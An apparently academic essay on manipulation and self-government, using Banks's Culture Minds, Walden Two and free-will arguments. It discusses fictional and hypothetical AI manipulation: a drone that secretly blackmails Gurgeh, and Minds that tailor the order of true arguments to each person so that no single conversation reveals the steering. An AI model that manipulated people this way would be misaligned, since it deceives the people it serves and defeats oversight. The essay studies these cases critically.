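Schooling is hard to judge because small children can't yet weigh many reasons. A teacher who trains a four-year-old not to hit people partly bypasses the child's reasoning, but the child can later learn the reasons for the rule and reject it if they are bad. A school that punished pupils for asking why would be much closer to manipulation. The Culture's education reminds people that others suffer, which is true and gives them a reason to care, so by nearly every account that part of it isn't manipulation.

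The Culture's games look more like manipulation. Banks says that they divert megalomaniacs, but they keep a would-be tyrant busy without giving him a reason to give up tyranny. If the Minds put a game in his way for that purpose, they are manipulating him by Klenk's standard, though they may be justified because of the people he would otherwise hurt. On Noggle's account, more depends on whether the player is making a mistake. Someone who thinks every morning that he ought to stop and never does is making one, but another player might decide after careful thought that the game is the best use of his time.

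### Gurgeh's two languages

In *The Player of Games*, the Culture sends Jernau Gurgeh to the Empire of Azad, where he speaks the imperial language, Eächic, all the time. His drone companion, Flere-Imsaho, notices that he is changing. Its superiors had warned it that Culture people who stop speaking Marain, the Culture's language, for a long time begin to think and act differently. The drone thinks Eächic replaces compassion with sentimentality and cooperation with aggression. It privately suspects that Marain is overrated, but it defers to the Minds, who still think highly of the language. Gurgeh goes back to speaking Marain.

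Neither language is neutral. Banks admitted as much to Roberts about Marain, which is meant to encourage humane thinking. The drone might therefore argue that Gurgeh has to speak some language, that any language will influence him, and that he may as well speak the better one.

Defenders of nudges, which are subtle changes to how choices are presented, often make the same argument. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, so it might as well be the salad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a man on a packed train is bound to bump into other passengers, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Likewise, the drone isn't entitled to pick a language for Gurgeh just because some language will influence him. But the drone has a defence that the man lacks, because it is returning Gurgeh to the outlook he arrived with, much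 as someone might pull a passenger back onto the train after the crowd has pushed him out.

Whether the drone manipulates Gurgeh depends largely on what it tells him, as three invented versions of their conversation show. In the first, the drone says that Eächic seems to be changing how he thinks and asks whether he would like to speak Marain. In the second, it switches to Marain without comment, and he follows. In the third, it falsely claims that its Eächic translator is broken.

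The open request is not manipulation on any of the five accounts. Marain may still affect Gurgeh in ways he never reasons about, but he has considered whether to let it. The false excuse is manipulation on nearly all of them, because it deceives him and gives him no real reason to switch. The accounts disagree about the silent switch. Susser and colleagues would probably object if it relied on his not noticing what the drone was doing, and Sunstein could object that the drone could have asked him but didn't. Klenk's verdict would depend on whether the drone cared about helping Gurgeh see reasons clearly or was simply following its briefing, which is a fair question given its private doubts about Marain.

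On Noggle's account, whether Gurgeh is manipulated depends on whose standards decide what counts as a mistake, and philosophers disagree about that. If the influencer's own standards decide, a drone that sincerely thinks Gurgeh's new attitudes are faulty isn't manipulating him when it silently changes them back. But an Azadian courtier who sincerely admired aggression wouldn't be manipulating him by encouraging it either. If the standards are objective, at most one of them is innocent, and we have to decide which values are better before we can say who manipulated Gurgeh. In that case, we can't settle the charge against the Minds without first judging their values.

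The rest of Gurgeh's mission is easier to judge. The Minds need a human to front their plan to undermine the empire. The end of the novel reveals that the drone Flere-Imsaho, in disguise, had helped Gurgeh cheat at a game and then blackmailed him, which led him to accept the mission. The drone secretly exploited his pride to steer his decision, which is almost exactly what Susser and colleagues mean by manipulation.

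### Kindness, openness and innocent intentions

On most accounts, influence can be manipulative even when it is kindly meant, so the drone's concern for Gurgeh bears more on whether it did wrong than on whether it manipulated him. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that someone who manipulates you into achieving your own goal still imposes an end on you, because you were free to decide whether and how to pursue that goal. Barnhill is a partial exception, since her definition covers only influence that makes people fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically, or probably, against their own interests.

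Sunstein's *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons why manipulation is wrong. The first, which comes from Kant's ethics, is that manipulation takes away people's agency and insults their dignity. The second is that it often reduces their welfare, because the manipulator replaces their choices with his own and usually knows less about their lives than they do.

The argument from welfare is much weaker against a Mind, which might know more about a citizen's circumstances than the citizen does. The more capable and benevolent the manipulator, the more the case against manipulation has to rest on agency and dignity. Anyone who thinks only welfare matters will struggle to say what is wrong with a Mind that manipulates people skilfully for their own good. But a Mind could know someone well without knowing which theory of well-being is correct, so it could still be wrong about what is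 good for them.

Openness matters more. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023), a framework for judging influence, distinguishes between hiding an intention to influence someone and hiding the means. A person may know that a social media feed aims to keep them watching without knowing that it does so by gradually recommending conspiracy theories. Similarly, Gurgeh could know that Marain's designers wanted to encourage humane thinking without knowing which features of its grammar do this. The drone could disclose the intention in a sentence, but explaining the means might take a long course in linguistics.

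Sunstein (2025) argues in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2* that a convincing objection to a nudge is less likely when its ends are legitimate and it is fully transparent and open to public scrutiny. Marain could come close to this standard if the Minds published everything they knew about its effects and let citizens vote on changes. The remaining difficulty is that most citizens would read the explanation in Marain, with minds that the language had helped to form. Gurgeh, who has used two languages in daily life, is better placed than most of them to judge the explanation.

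Disclosure also fails when an influence works even on people who know about it. Janice knew what her father was doing, and when researchers warned people about a biased writing assistant, their opinions still moved towards the views in its suggestions. If knowing about Marain's influence didn't help anyone resist it, disclosure would be more honest than secrecy but would do little to protect them.

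On most accounts, manipulation requires intent. The language Eächic evolved without a designer, so on these accounts nobody manipulated Gurgeh when it made him more aggressive, although somebody may have manipulated him by leading him back to kinder values. This seems backwards only if manipulation has to make people worse, but whether someone was manipulated is a separate question from whether they changed for the worse.

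A manipulator may not need to intend anything sinister. The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to want to get your way and be reckless about how you do it, and that you may not realise you are doing this. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan doesn't consciously want them to feel guilty, yet she seems to be manipulating them.

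By this reasoning, the Minds could manipulate people while sincerely denying it. A Mind that wanted a peaceful Orbital might keep any custom that was followed by fewer quarrels, without asking why it worked. Some of those customs might work by making people ashamed to complain. The Mind would have less excuse than Joan, because it could easily have investigated.

### People who do not exist yet

The Minds could most thoroughly shape people they have not yet created. It is hard to see how anyone could manipulate these people, since they have no decisions to influence and no capacity for deliberation to disrespect. Renzo says that manipulation exploits a person's ability to respond to reasons, which an embryo doesn't have. The literature on free will does use "manipulation" for programming all or most of a person's mind, but that is very different from cases such as guilt trips and hotel prices.

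Influencing someone can still be manipulation if the influence begins before they exist. Suppose a man writes a letter full of lies for a grandchild who will be born in thirty years. If she reads it at twenty and believes it, he has deceived her.

The letter misleads a mind that could have formed its beliefs in some other way. A genetic change that gives someone an even temper helps to make the mind in the first place, so there is no earlier version of the person for it to mislead. If a child grows up calmer than she would otherwise have been, "manipulated" seems the wrong word for what happened to her. She may still have a different complaint, for example that nobody had the right to choose her temperament.

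Some traits are more like the letter. Suppose the Minds altered every child's genes to create a slight tendency to believe anything said in a Mind's tone of voice. A Mind that later used that voice to win an argument would be exploiting a weakness that an existing person didn't know she had. This would be manipulation by the standards of Susser and colleagues, and by Noggle's too if it led her to trust the Mind more than the evidence warranted. The manipulation would take place in the conversation that the genetic change had prepared her for.

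By contrast, a gene that improved people's memory or their ability to spot bad arguments would make them harder to manipulate. Most of the inherited changes that Banks lists, such as faster healing and sharper senses, don't seem to give the Minds any power over the people who have them. The suspected removal of xenophobia is harder to classify. Xenophobia often rests on false beliefs about strangers, so removing it might prevent more mistakes than it caused. The change would be more worrying if it also made people slow to notice real threats, especially from a Mind.

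The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is because it infringes some other right, never simply because it is manipulation. Critics of her view have to find clear cases of wrongful manipulation that infringe no other right. If she is correct, anyone who objects to the Minds' genetic choices should say which of the child's rights the Minds infringed, and need not settle whether the Minds manipulated the child.

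### True arguments from a perfect predictor

These puzzles about existence don't arise when a Mind talks to an adult. Suppose the Mind says only true things and argues well, but can predict exactly how each sentence will affect her.

Shaping someone's values isn't manipulation merely because the AI can predict the result. A good mathematics teacher often knows that a student will accept a proof, and even which line will convince him. She isn't manipulating him, because the proof is sound and she shows it to him for that reason.

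The way the Mind chooses its arguments matters more. Suppose there are twelve good reasons for building a new harbour and eight good reasons against it. A Mind that wants the harbour could give each citizen only the three reasons in favour that will move that person most. Everything it said would be true and relevant, but the citizens would think the question was more one-sided than it is. On Noggle's account, this is trickery. A lawyer in court also argues selectively, but everyone knows which side the lawyer is on and hears from the other side as well.

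Suppose the Mind gives all twenty reasons. It still has to choose their order and wording. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when a doctor tells them that 90 per cent of patients survive than when the doctor says that 10 per cent die. A doctor can give both figures but has to say one first. An ordinary doctor may not know how that choice will affect a particular patient, but the Mind always knows.

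Suppose 100 patients are each deciding whether to have the same operation. Each will accept if she hears the survival rate first and refuse if she hears the death rate first. The Mind hopes that 50 particular patients will accept and the other 50 will refuse. If it picks the order that leads each patient to the choice it hopes for, all 100 will do what it wants, even though each hears both figures. If it picks each patient's order by tossing a coin, about 50 will do what it wants.

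An inspector would find nothing wrong with any one of these conversations, and could detect the manipulation only by comparing many of them and knowing what the Mind had hoped for in each. Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone who treats reasons as "causal levers" rather than as justifications, and the Mind uses even the order of two true statements as a lever.

The coin is fairer, but it leaves a serious medical decision to chance. A better doctor would tell the patient that the order seems to be affecting her and help her think until it no longer did. The Mind would also know what she would choose after that conversation. But foresight can't be what makes an influence manipulative, because the Mind can't avoid foreseeing her choice and would then be manipulating her whenever it spoke to her. It can still choose words that help her understand, and use the same words whether or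 not it likes the decision she is going to make.

Even if the Mind behaves perfectly, its influence may be hard to resist, which Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues list as a separate reason why an influence may be unethical. A proof can be hard to resist too, but a careful reader would notice an error in it. If the Mind could have talked the patient into the opposite decision just as easily, her feeling convinced is almost no evidence that the decision is right. She has to rely on the Mind's honesty, which she can't check from inside the conversation.

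## Whether people shaped from birth can govern themselves

An adult who talks to a persuasive Mind already has values of her own, but a small child has hardly any. In *Walden Two*, a 1948 novel by the American psychologist B. F. Skinner, a planner called Frazier makes use of this by founding a small rural community where what he calls behavioural engineering replaces ordinary child-rearing. When a visitor asks whether children who miss a picnic are ever jealous, a nursery worker doesn't understand the question.

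Frazier gets this result through training that is over by the age of six. Each child of three or four receives a lollipop coated in powdered sugar, which would show a single lick, and may eat it later only if it is untouched. The adults teach the children to hide the lollipop and distract themselves with a game. In a later lesson, the children wear lollipops round their necks for hours. At another stage, they come home hungry from a long walk and have to stand for five minutes in front of bowls of hot soup. Then a coin toss decides who may eat and who must wait another five minutes. Frazier says the losers resent their luck but seldom the winners.

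The adults who grow up this way do what the planners have arranged for them to want. The philosopher Robert Kane (2019), in *Dimensions of Responsibility*, distinguishes freedom of action, the power to act on the will one has, from freedom of will, the power to form that will. Frazier's people have plenty of freedom of action but, in Kane's view, lack freedom of will. Kane calls what the planners do covert, non-constraining control, because people don't notice it and it never stops them from doing as they like. Fischer (2000), in *The Significance of Free Will by Robert Kane*, a review of one of Kane's earlier books, gives two more examples: a neurosurgeon who secretly implants a whole set of desires, and a dictator who produces them with conditioning or drugs.

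Skinner saw the same gap but drew the opposite lesson. In a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society* (2020), he says that people feel free when they do what they want, then asks, "But why does he want to do them?" He thought that everyone's wants have causes, so a planner only replaces haphazard causes with carefully chosen ones. The novel is not evidence that this would work. Even its narrator, a psychologist, suspects that Frazier can't have tested most of his methods in ten years and is working on faith.

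### Wants that fit together

Philosophers disagree about whether people like Frazier's govern themselves, largely because they disagree about whether a person's past matters. On a structural view, a person governs herself if her wants fit together and she endorses them now. On a historical view, how she came to have those wants also matters.

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known structural account in 1971. He argued that a person acts of her own free will when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. A smoker who wants a cigarette, but also wants not to act on that desire, doesn't meet this condition if she lights up. The philosopher Taylor Cyr calls accounts like this "structuralist" because they depend only on how a person's psychology is arranged when she acts.

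Oda is an imaginary Culture citizen whose upbringing the Minds planned so that she would be easy to live with. She cares about her neighbours' wishes almost as much as her own, is glad to be like that, and has no conflicting desires. She passes Frankfurt's test more easily than most people would, because inner conflict makes people fail it and a perfect shaper would leave her with none.

The usual objection, as Cyr describes it, is that many of us would doubt that a criminal acted freely if we learned that brainwashers had recently convinced him that some terrible act was the best thing to do, however well the act fitted his new desires. Frankfurt accepted that someone to whom a manipulator has given a new character is responsible for what that character leads her to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this biting "a fairly large bullet".

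Alfred Mele invented the case of Ann and Beth to show why a structural test isn't enough. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because, after examining her values, she has put philosophy above nearly everything else. Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things and publishes less. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he has brainwashers study Ann and, without Beth's knowledge, give Beth Ann's ranking of values and erase any that compete. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy and, on reflection, fully endorses her new devotion.

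The two women are now alike in every respect that a structural test can detect, so the test must yield the same result for both. Yet Ann seems to be living by her own values, while Beth, at least at first, seems to be living by the dean's. If so, the difference between them must lie in their pasts.

### How the wants arose

John Christman's historical account is roughly that a person's want is her own if she didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted had she been paying attention, provided she wasn't deceiving herself. Beth would surely have resisted. For Mele, the problem is that the brainwashers bypassed the abilities Beth normally uses to control her mental life, and left her with values she can't in practice shed.

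Oda's upbringing is not obviously objectionable on either account. A newborn has almost no such abilities to bypass and no settled values to overwrite, so nobody did to her what the dean did to Beth. Looking back as an adult, she would probably find little to resist, but she would be judging her upbringing by standards it gave her. But Christman requires her reflection to be free of distortion, so a critic could check whether the Minds had made her unusually incurious about where her values came from. That would be a defect even if she were happy with all of them.

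Mele's condition is negative, because it requires only that certain bad things didn't happen to a person. Fischer argues in *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021) for a positive condition, which requires that something good did happen. He and Mark Ravizza had earlier argued that the process by which people decide must become their own. Suppose that at thirty Oda spends a year on a poor planet, argues with people who think her soft, gives up some of her values and keeps the rest. The trip needn't matter under a negative condition, but under a positive one it might be part of how values that the Minds picked became hers.

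### A goddess, an embryo and a murder

Mele's later zygote argument concerns someone designed before birth. In the case, which Fischer's *Zygote Argument Remixed* quotes, the goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She lives in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, and she knows enough about both to work out the consequences of anything she does. She assembles an embryo atom by atom and places it in a woman called Mary. It grows into Ernie, a man with excellent self-control who, thirty years later, thinks carefully and decides to do exactly what Diana planned.

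1. Because of how Diana produced his embryo in a deterministic universe, Ernie is not free and is not responsible for anything he does.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between how Ernie's embryo came to exist and how any normal human embryo comes to exist in a deterministic universe.
3. Therefore nobody in a deterministic universe is free or responsible.

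Derk Pereboom reaches the same conclusion through four stories in which Professor Plum kills a woman called White for personal gain. The philosopher John Danaher, in a summary for IEET, an institute for technology ethics, explains that Plum's decision meets the usual conditions for freedom in all four. In the first, neuroscientists intervene directly in Plum's brain to make him reason selfishly. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason that way. In the third, his family and community trained him into it when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic universe.

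1. Plum is not responsible for the killing in the first case.
2. No difference between one case and the next affects whether he is responsible.
3. Therefore he is not responsible in the fourth case.
4. The fourth case is like any other decision in a deterministic universe, so nobody there is responsible for what they decide.

Pereboom's explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control settle what he does in every case. The second and third cases resemble what the critics suspect the Minds of doing with genes and schooling. But the critics can't simply borrow his argument, or Mele's, because both men use a designed or manipulated person to cast doubt on everybody's freedom. If determinism is true and the arguments are sound, Oda isn't free, and neither is anyone who grew up without Minds.

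The philosopher Kristin Mickelson gives a different explanation, which wouldn't help the critics either. She suggests that Ernie's real problem is luck in how he was made, since he didn't create himself in the way that free will would require. The same is true of ordinary people, so if she is right about what free will requires, no one can have it, whether or not the universe is deterministic.

### Accepting the designed person, or finding a difference

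Compatibilists, who think freedom is possible in a deterministic universe, have two main replies. McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the manipulation argument*, gives the hard-line reply. He admits that it is attractive to say a radically manipulated person isn't free or responsible, but he thinks we should resist it. He prefers to start with the ordinary Plum of the fourth case, who doesn't obviously lack responsibility. If nothing important changes from case to case, Plum doesn't obviously lack it in the first case either. Oda would then be as free as anyone else, so long as she can think and control herself as well as they can.

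A soft-line reply accepts that manipulation takes away freedom and looks for a feature of manipulation that ordinary causes lack. Pereboom points out in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that anyone who gives this reply needs a plausible condition for responsibility that Plum meets in some of the cases but not in others.

A relevant difference between manipulation and ordinary causation is easiest to find in Pereboom's first case, where others control a person's brain directly. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) contends that such a person isn't really acting at all. Mickelson, writing earlier as Demetriou in *The Soft-line Solution*, also preferred a soft-line reply, which relies on such a difference, and thought McKenna's hard-line reply failed against many plausible readings of Pereboom's argument. This does little to help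 the Culture's critics, because nobody has accused the Minds of steering citizens' thoughts from moment to moment, and a citizen whose upbringing the Minds planned may still do all her own thinking.

Fischer holds that people are responsible for a decision only if the process behind it responds to reasons. If a hidden neurologist controls someone's brain, that person would make the same choice whatever reasons they had against it. Normal deliberation does respond to reasons, even in a deterministic universe. In his reply to Mele, Fischer imagines Ernie's parents conceiving him with various plans for what he will do thirty years later, and argues that those plans don't affect whether he is responsible as an adult. By the same standard, a planned upbringing could leave Oda fully responsible. She would fail Fischer's condition only where her upbringing had left her unable to respond to reasons,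 for example if no evidence could persuade her that a Mind was wrong.

Other compatibilists think the designer's intention matters, because Diana chose Ernie in order to bring about his act and didn't just cause it. Kane and Fischer reject this view, since the same process in the same brain should have the same effect on someone's freedom whether a goddess or the weather started it. Pereboom, too, replaces his neuroscientists with a machine that formed by chance, and he thinks Plum still isn't responsible.

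Critics can draw a better argument from Kane's own theory, because he denies that people's choices are always determined. He thinks we form our wills through "self-forming actions", undetermined choices in which we could willingly go either way. A businesswoman on her way to an important meeting might see an assault and be torn between stopping to help and hurrying on. Whichever she does, she helps make herself the kind of person who would do it. Oda may never face such a choice, because her upbringing has removed one of the competing motives.

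That is a serious complaint about a perfectly shaped citizen, but the Culture's citizens have more inner conflict than that. When Gurgeh had the chance to cheat, he was torn between his pride and his principles, and he chose badly. Kane's theory also requires chance events to happen in the brain in the right way at the right time, and he accepts that whether they do is an open scientific question.

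A Mind might also stand ready to shape people but rarely need to. Suppose it watches 1,000 children and will secretly adjust any who start to enjoy cruelty. Ten do, and the other 990 grow up kind without its help. Fischer quotes Kane as once agreeing that a controller who never intervened in someone's life would not affect that person's responsibility. But Kane's 2019 essay includes the argument that the controller's mere presence rules out self-forming actions, because it removes the power to choose otherwise.

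Fischer disagrees, using an example from John Locke. A sleeping man is carried into a locked room, wakes to find someone there whom he has longed to see, and gladly stays. Fischer thinks the man stays freely, although he couldn't have left. The 990 children seem to be in the same position. Their kindness is their own, even if a power would have overruled them had they chosen otherwise.

### The virtue of accident

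Frazier's best argument is that nobody escapes shaping. He tells his visitors that society gets hold of every child while the child is helpless, whether or not anyone has thought about the methods. He would rather plan frustration than leave it to chance, which he says makes a few people brave and others cruel or fearful. "But what is the virtue of accident?" he asks. *Behavior control and design* (2012) quotes a defender of the novel who says its critics would have admired the same community if they had found it in some remote place where it had evolved naturally.

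The argument does show that the critics can't demand an upbringing free of other people's influence, since a child whom nobody influenced would not learn a language. Chance doesn't make anyone self-governing either. A woman who is timid because of an accidental fright in childhood didn't choose her timidity, just as Oda didn't choose her kindness.

In *What's Wrong with Walden Two?*, the philosopher Pedro Tabensky argues against Kane that a properly lived human life must remain exposed to reversals nobody can foresee. For him, Walden Two's fault is that it promises too much control over life. But this objection would count against any very safe society, including an unplanned one. Frazier could also reply that he is preparing children for misfortunes beyond his control.

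Joel Feinberg's work on children's rights offers a more exact test. He argued that some rights are held in trust for a child until she is old enough to use them. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) gives his example that cutting off the legs of a baby who can't yet walk would violate her right to walk later. In the same way, adults can close off a child's options before she can consider them. Feinberg wanted courts to send children into adulthood with as many opportunities as possible.

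By that measure a Culture child does very well. She has centuries to live, can change sex, and may study almost anything or travel almost anywhere. But no upbringing can keep every future open. Four hours a day at the violin leaves less time for mathematics, and most of us would want to prevent a child from becoming a torturer. Feinberg partly avoided this problem by suggesting that adults follow the child's natural tendencies, but this guidance fails when the adults have also chosen those tendencies. If the Minds gave Oda a love of gardens and no interest in government, they could let her do whatever she liked and still have decided most of what she did.

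A person's ability to reconsider matters more than the number of her options. Someone raised to be a gardener can become a politician if she can imagine wanting to be one, meet people who want that, and judge their reasons. An upbringing that damaged this ability would close off many futures at once, including some that nobody had thought of.

Jürgen Habermas objected to the genetic design of children because of the relation it creates between designer and designed. Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?* explains that, for him, people can take part in moral discussion only if each can see herself as the author of her own life and treats others as authors of theirs. The designer alters, "in an asymmetrical and irrevocable way", the conditions in which another person will form an identity. If parents push a daughter towards medicine through words and deeds, she can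 eventually answer them back, but she can't respond in that way to genes they chose for her.

Critics call Habermas naive about biology because there is no gene for being a doctor, but his argument requires only that some genetic changes make certain kinds of life much more likely. A greater difficulty is that all genetic choices for children are one-sided. This includes screening embryos for a fatal disease, which he was willing to allow because the future person would presumably agree to it. A child also can't contest the genes she gets by chance.

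Habermas can still answer Frazier's question by saying that accident is better because it leaves a person without a co-author. Oda may not have chosen her even temper in either case, but if the Minds picked it for a purpose, part of her life carries out their plan. In *Freedom and Indoctrination*, Garnett (2015) makes a similar idea central to manipulation. He argues that ordinary indoctrination takes away what he calls social autonomy, roughly the freedom from being subject to other people's wills, and that this also explains the more fanciful cases. Only an agent with a will can take away that freedom, so a designer could make a difference to self-government even if, as Kane and Fischer think, she makes none to responsibility.

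How much a designer affects people's ability to govern themselves depends on what happens afterwards. American officials drafted most of Japan's constitution during the occupation after the Second World War, and the Japanese did not amend it in the 75 years after it took effect in 1947. Few people would conclude that the Japanese don't govern themselves. They can amend the document, they elect their own parliament, and the occupation ended in 1952. If the officials had stayed to run the schools and decide which amendments people heard about, the same unamended text would be much better evidence of foreign rule.

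Habermas's concern that genetic choices are irrevocable is less of a problem in the Culture. Its technology can change an adult's body thoroughly, so a genetic choice need not be permanent, and the Minds who influenced Oda's upbringing may still be there for her to question. But unlike the American officials, the Minds never leave, and their presence does not make the relation more equal.

### Parents and Minds

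The Minds could differ from parents in how precisely they shape a child, how many independent influences she has, how many people they shape at once, and whether she can outgrow them. The comparison with ordinary upbringing is therefore a better defense of some kinds of shaping than of others.

| | A family | Walden Two | The Culture, if its critics are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Children often surprise their parents | Planners test and adjust their methods | Minds can predict the result |
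| Influences | Parents, friends, teachers and strangers who disagree | Mainly one code of conduct | Many Minds with nearly the same values |
| Reach | A few children | One community in a large country | Thirty trillion people |
| Outgrowing the teacher | Usual by adulthood | Possible, since the planners are human | Hardly possible for a human |

Suppose parents try to pass on their politics and succeed with seven children in ten. Among a million children, 300,000 will grow up to disagree with their parents. An AI that failed with only one child in 10,000 would leave just 100 who disagreed. Reliability alone doesn't make an influence wrong, since a good mathematics teacher also brings nearly every student to the same answers. But the failures of ordinary parents unintentionally protect self-government, because they leave the next generation with many people who see things differently.

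Independent influences also protect a child's ability to govern herself. If she has five teachers and each independently has an even chance of leaving out some important objection, the chance that she never hears it is one in 32. If all five take their lessons from the same Mind, the chance is one in two. Adding more Minds with the same outlook would give her little extra protection.

It matters how many people a planner shapes, because people often revise their values after meeting someone who lives differently. A girl whose family raised her to be timid may have a bold friend at school. If one planner had raised everyone on her Orbital to be timid, she might not realise that she had anything to revise. Walden Two's members could meet outsiders by walking into the next town. The Culture has neighbours, a Peace faction and some citizens without the usual genetic alterations, but an ordinary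 person might live for 400 years without getting to know any of them.

None of these three differences would make Oda incapable of governing herself. A precise upbringing could aim to make her curious and hard to fool, even if every child on the Orbital received it. She would then have a better claim to her values than many people on Earth have to theirs, since few of us have carefully examined what our parents taught us. If the Minds instead used their precision to make certain questions uninteresting to her, she could endorse all her desires and still be following their plan.

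Oda would find it hard to tell which of these had happened, because she can't outgrow the Minds. A teenager who catches her father in a weak argument has reason to re-examine the rest of what he taught her. By thirty she may know more than he does, and later he may depend on her. A Mind remains far more capable than Oda for her whole life, so she can spot its errors only when they are obvious or another Mind points them out. Gurgeh, one of the best game players in the Culture, spends years in the company of the drone Flere-Imsaho and never finds out that it had blackmailed him under another identity, though Banks tells the reader.

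## What a society loses when nobody disagrees

Oda would be more likely to find out that a Mind was wrong if somebody she knew disagreed with it, but in a fully shaped society nobody would. Some of the best-known political writers would have seen this lack of disagreement as an achievement, because they thought people would be better off without political conflict.

### The case for harmony

In *The Republic*, Plato made unity the chief good of a city. In Benjamin Jowett's translation, his Socrates asks whether any evil could be greater than "discord and distraction and plurality where unity ought to reign". He compares the best city to a body that feels the pain when one finger is hurt, because everyone in it would share each citizen's joys and losses. Plato thought that private property and private families undermined this unity, so he denied both to the guardians, the class that would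 rule and defend the city. To get each class to accept its place, he also wanted everyone to believe a myth in which a god mixed gold into the rulers, silver into the soldiers, and iron or brass into the farmers and craftsmen.

Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, expected harmony to come from a change in the economy. In *Socialism: Utopian and Scientific* (1880), he argued that the state exists so that one class can hold down another. Once classes disappeared, the state would become unnecessary and die out, and administering things would replace governing people. The Culture looks much like this, since it has no class of owners and machines run its factories and transport.

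On both views, conflict is a symptom of something else, such as divided loyalties or the exploitation of one class by another, and nobody would miss it once the cause was gone. This is a sensible way to think about many conflicts. A country that ended hunger would also end food riots, and it would lose nothing of value by doing so.

Of the five routes to quiet, though, Engels relies mainly on abundance, while Plato relies heavily on shaping, and the founders of his city know that the myth is false. Plato's pupil Aristotle doubted that so much unity would be healthy. He thought a city consists of different kinds of people and would stop being a city if it became too unified, just as a harmony stops being a harmony when everyone sings the same note.

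### Plurality, adversaries and values that collide

The political theorist Hannah Arendt argued in *The Human Condition* (1958) that politics exists because people are plural, meaning that we are all human but nobody is the same as anyone else who has ever lived or will live. Every birth brings someone who could start something unexpected, and people show who they are by speaking and acting among others who see the world from different positions. She thought Plato had tried to escape politics by separating those who know what to do from those who do it.

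She also distrusted replacing government with administration. She called bureaucracy "rule by nobody" and warned that it can be especially tyrannical, partly because nobody has to answer for what it does. The Culture mostly avoids this danger because the Hub of an Orbital has a name and a voice, and it has to explain itself when residents complain, as it did over the cable cars.

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe thinks conflict can't be eliminated because every political "we" defines itself against a "they", so democracy should aim to turn enemies into adversaries. People try to destroy an enemy, but they fight an adversary's ideas while accepting the adversary's right to defend them. She also thinks every consensus leaves somebody out. She argued that when Western Europe's main left and right parties moved towards the centre in the 1990s, far-right parties gained support from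 people who felt nobody else offered them an alternative.

Jacobs reached a similar conclusion about the Culture in The New Atlantis. He thinks the novels show that a society without struggles at home will always need to create them abroad, and writes that "Utopia requires enemies." Contact's constant interference elsewhere fits this idea. But novels need conflict, so the books may make the Culture's enemies seem more necessary than they are.

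The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that some good things are incompatible. Complete liberty for the strong would destroy equality, and perfect justice leaves no room for mercy. People have to choose between such values, and even the best choice may involve a loss. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he wrote that if people agreed about ends, the only remaining questions would be technical, and "experts or machines" could settle them. He was referring to Engels's prediction that the administration of things would replace the government of people, which he thought rested on the mistaken belief that all human ends can fit together.

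None of this makes conflict good in itself. Suppose three friends are out walking and all want to climb the same hill. It would be silly for one of them to insist on a different hill just to create conflict. They lose nothing by agreeing, as long as any of them could have objected. But we would want an explanation if thirty trillion walkers all wanted to climb the same hill.

Arendt's argument supports the freedom to differ and to start something new. The three friends have this freedom even when they agree, and the members of a peaceful society would have it too if they could still surprise one another. People in a shaped society might not have it. If Oda's upbringing made certain political questions uninteresting to her, she has lost part of this freedom, however much variety there is in gardens and concerts.

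Mouffe's best evidence comes from societies where political decisions leave some people worse off. When parties agree to close a steelworks, the steelworkers still have something to be angry about, so a lack of political conflict suggests that someone is ignoring them. In a society with no hardship, a lack of conflict would be less suspicious. Her more general claim, that groups can't define themselves without opponents, might not hold for people whose psychology the Minds had changed.

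Berlin gives a stronger reason for suspicion. If values really conflict and there is no single correct way to rank them, we would expect free people to rank them differently. If everyone on an Orbital would always give up privacy for safety, that would be a reason to suspect shaping, just as unanimity about parkland would be. Berlin would add that these people have lost some privacy, even if none of them misses it. Someone who thinks privacy matters only to people who want it would disagree. Berlin's argument also doesn't require citizens to quarrel, because a single person can see what would be lost either way and feel torn.

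### Mill on silenced opinions

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the classic argument that disagreement corrects errors. A suppressed opinion may be true, and people who suppress it assume they can't be mistaken. More often, the suppressed opinion contains part of the truth, and the accepted view is incomplete without that part. Even if the accepted view is completely true, people who never have to defend it will hold it as a prejudice, without knowing the reasons for it. Eventually they may forget what it means and repeat it as a formula.

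Mill thought that as humanity improved, people would dispute fewer and fewer questions, and that human well-being could almost be measured by the number of important truths no longer in dispute. But he thought people lost something when they had no real opponents, and he wanted teachers to invent a substitute. He admired Socrates's method of questioning people until they saw that they did not understand their own opinions. He also pointed out that even the Roman Catholic Church listened to a "devil's advocate" before declaring someone a saint.

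Mill said that people need to hear objections from those who actually believe them and will do their utmost for them. A Mind playing devil's advocate wouldn't meet that requirement, even if it invented a better case against its own policy than any citizen could and presented it patiently to everybody. It would also choose which objections to raise, so if it had a blind spot, its objections would miss the same things.

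Mill's argument applies best to questions with better and worse answers. He made an exception for mathematics, where he thought all the arguments were on one side. His argument also applies less well to pure matters of taste, such as whether a park should have more oaks or more beeches. A society that agreed about trees might be duller, but a dissenter would have no error to correct.

### One hundred and one voters

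A theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785 helps show the value of independent judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it applies to a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of choosing correctly, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then a majority vote is more likely to be correct as the group grows, with a probability that approaches certainty.

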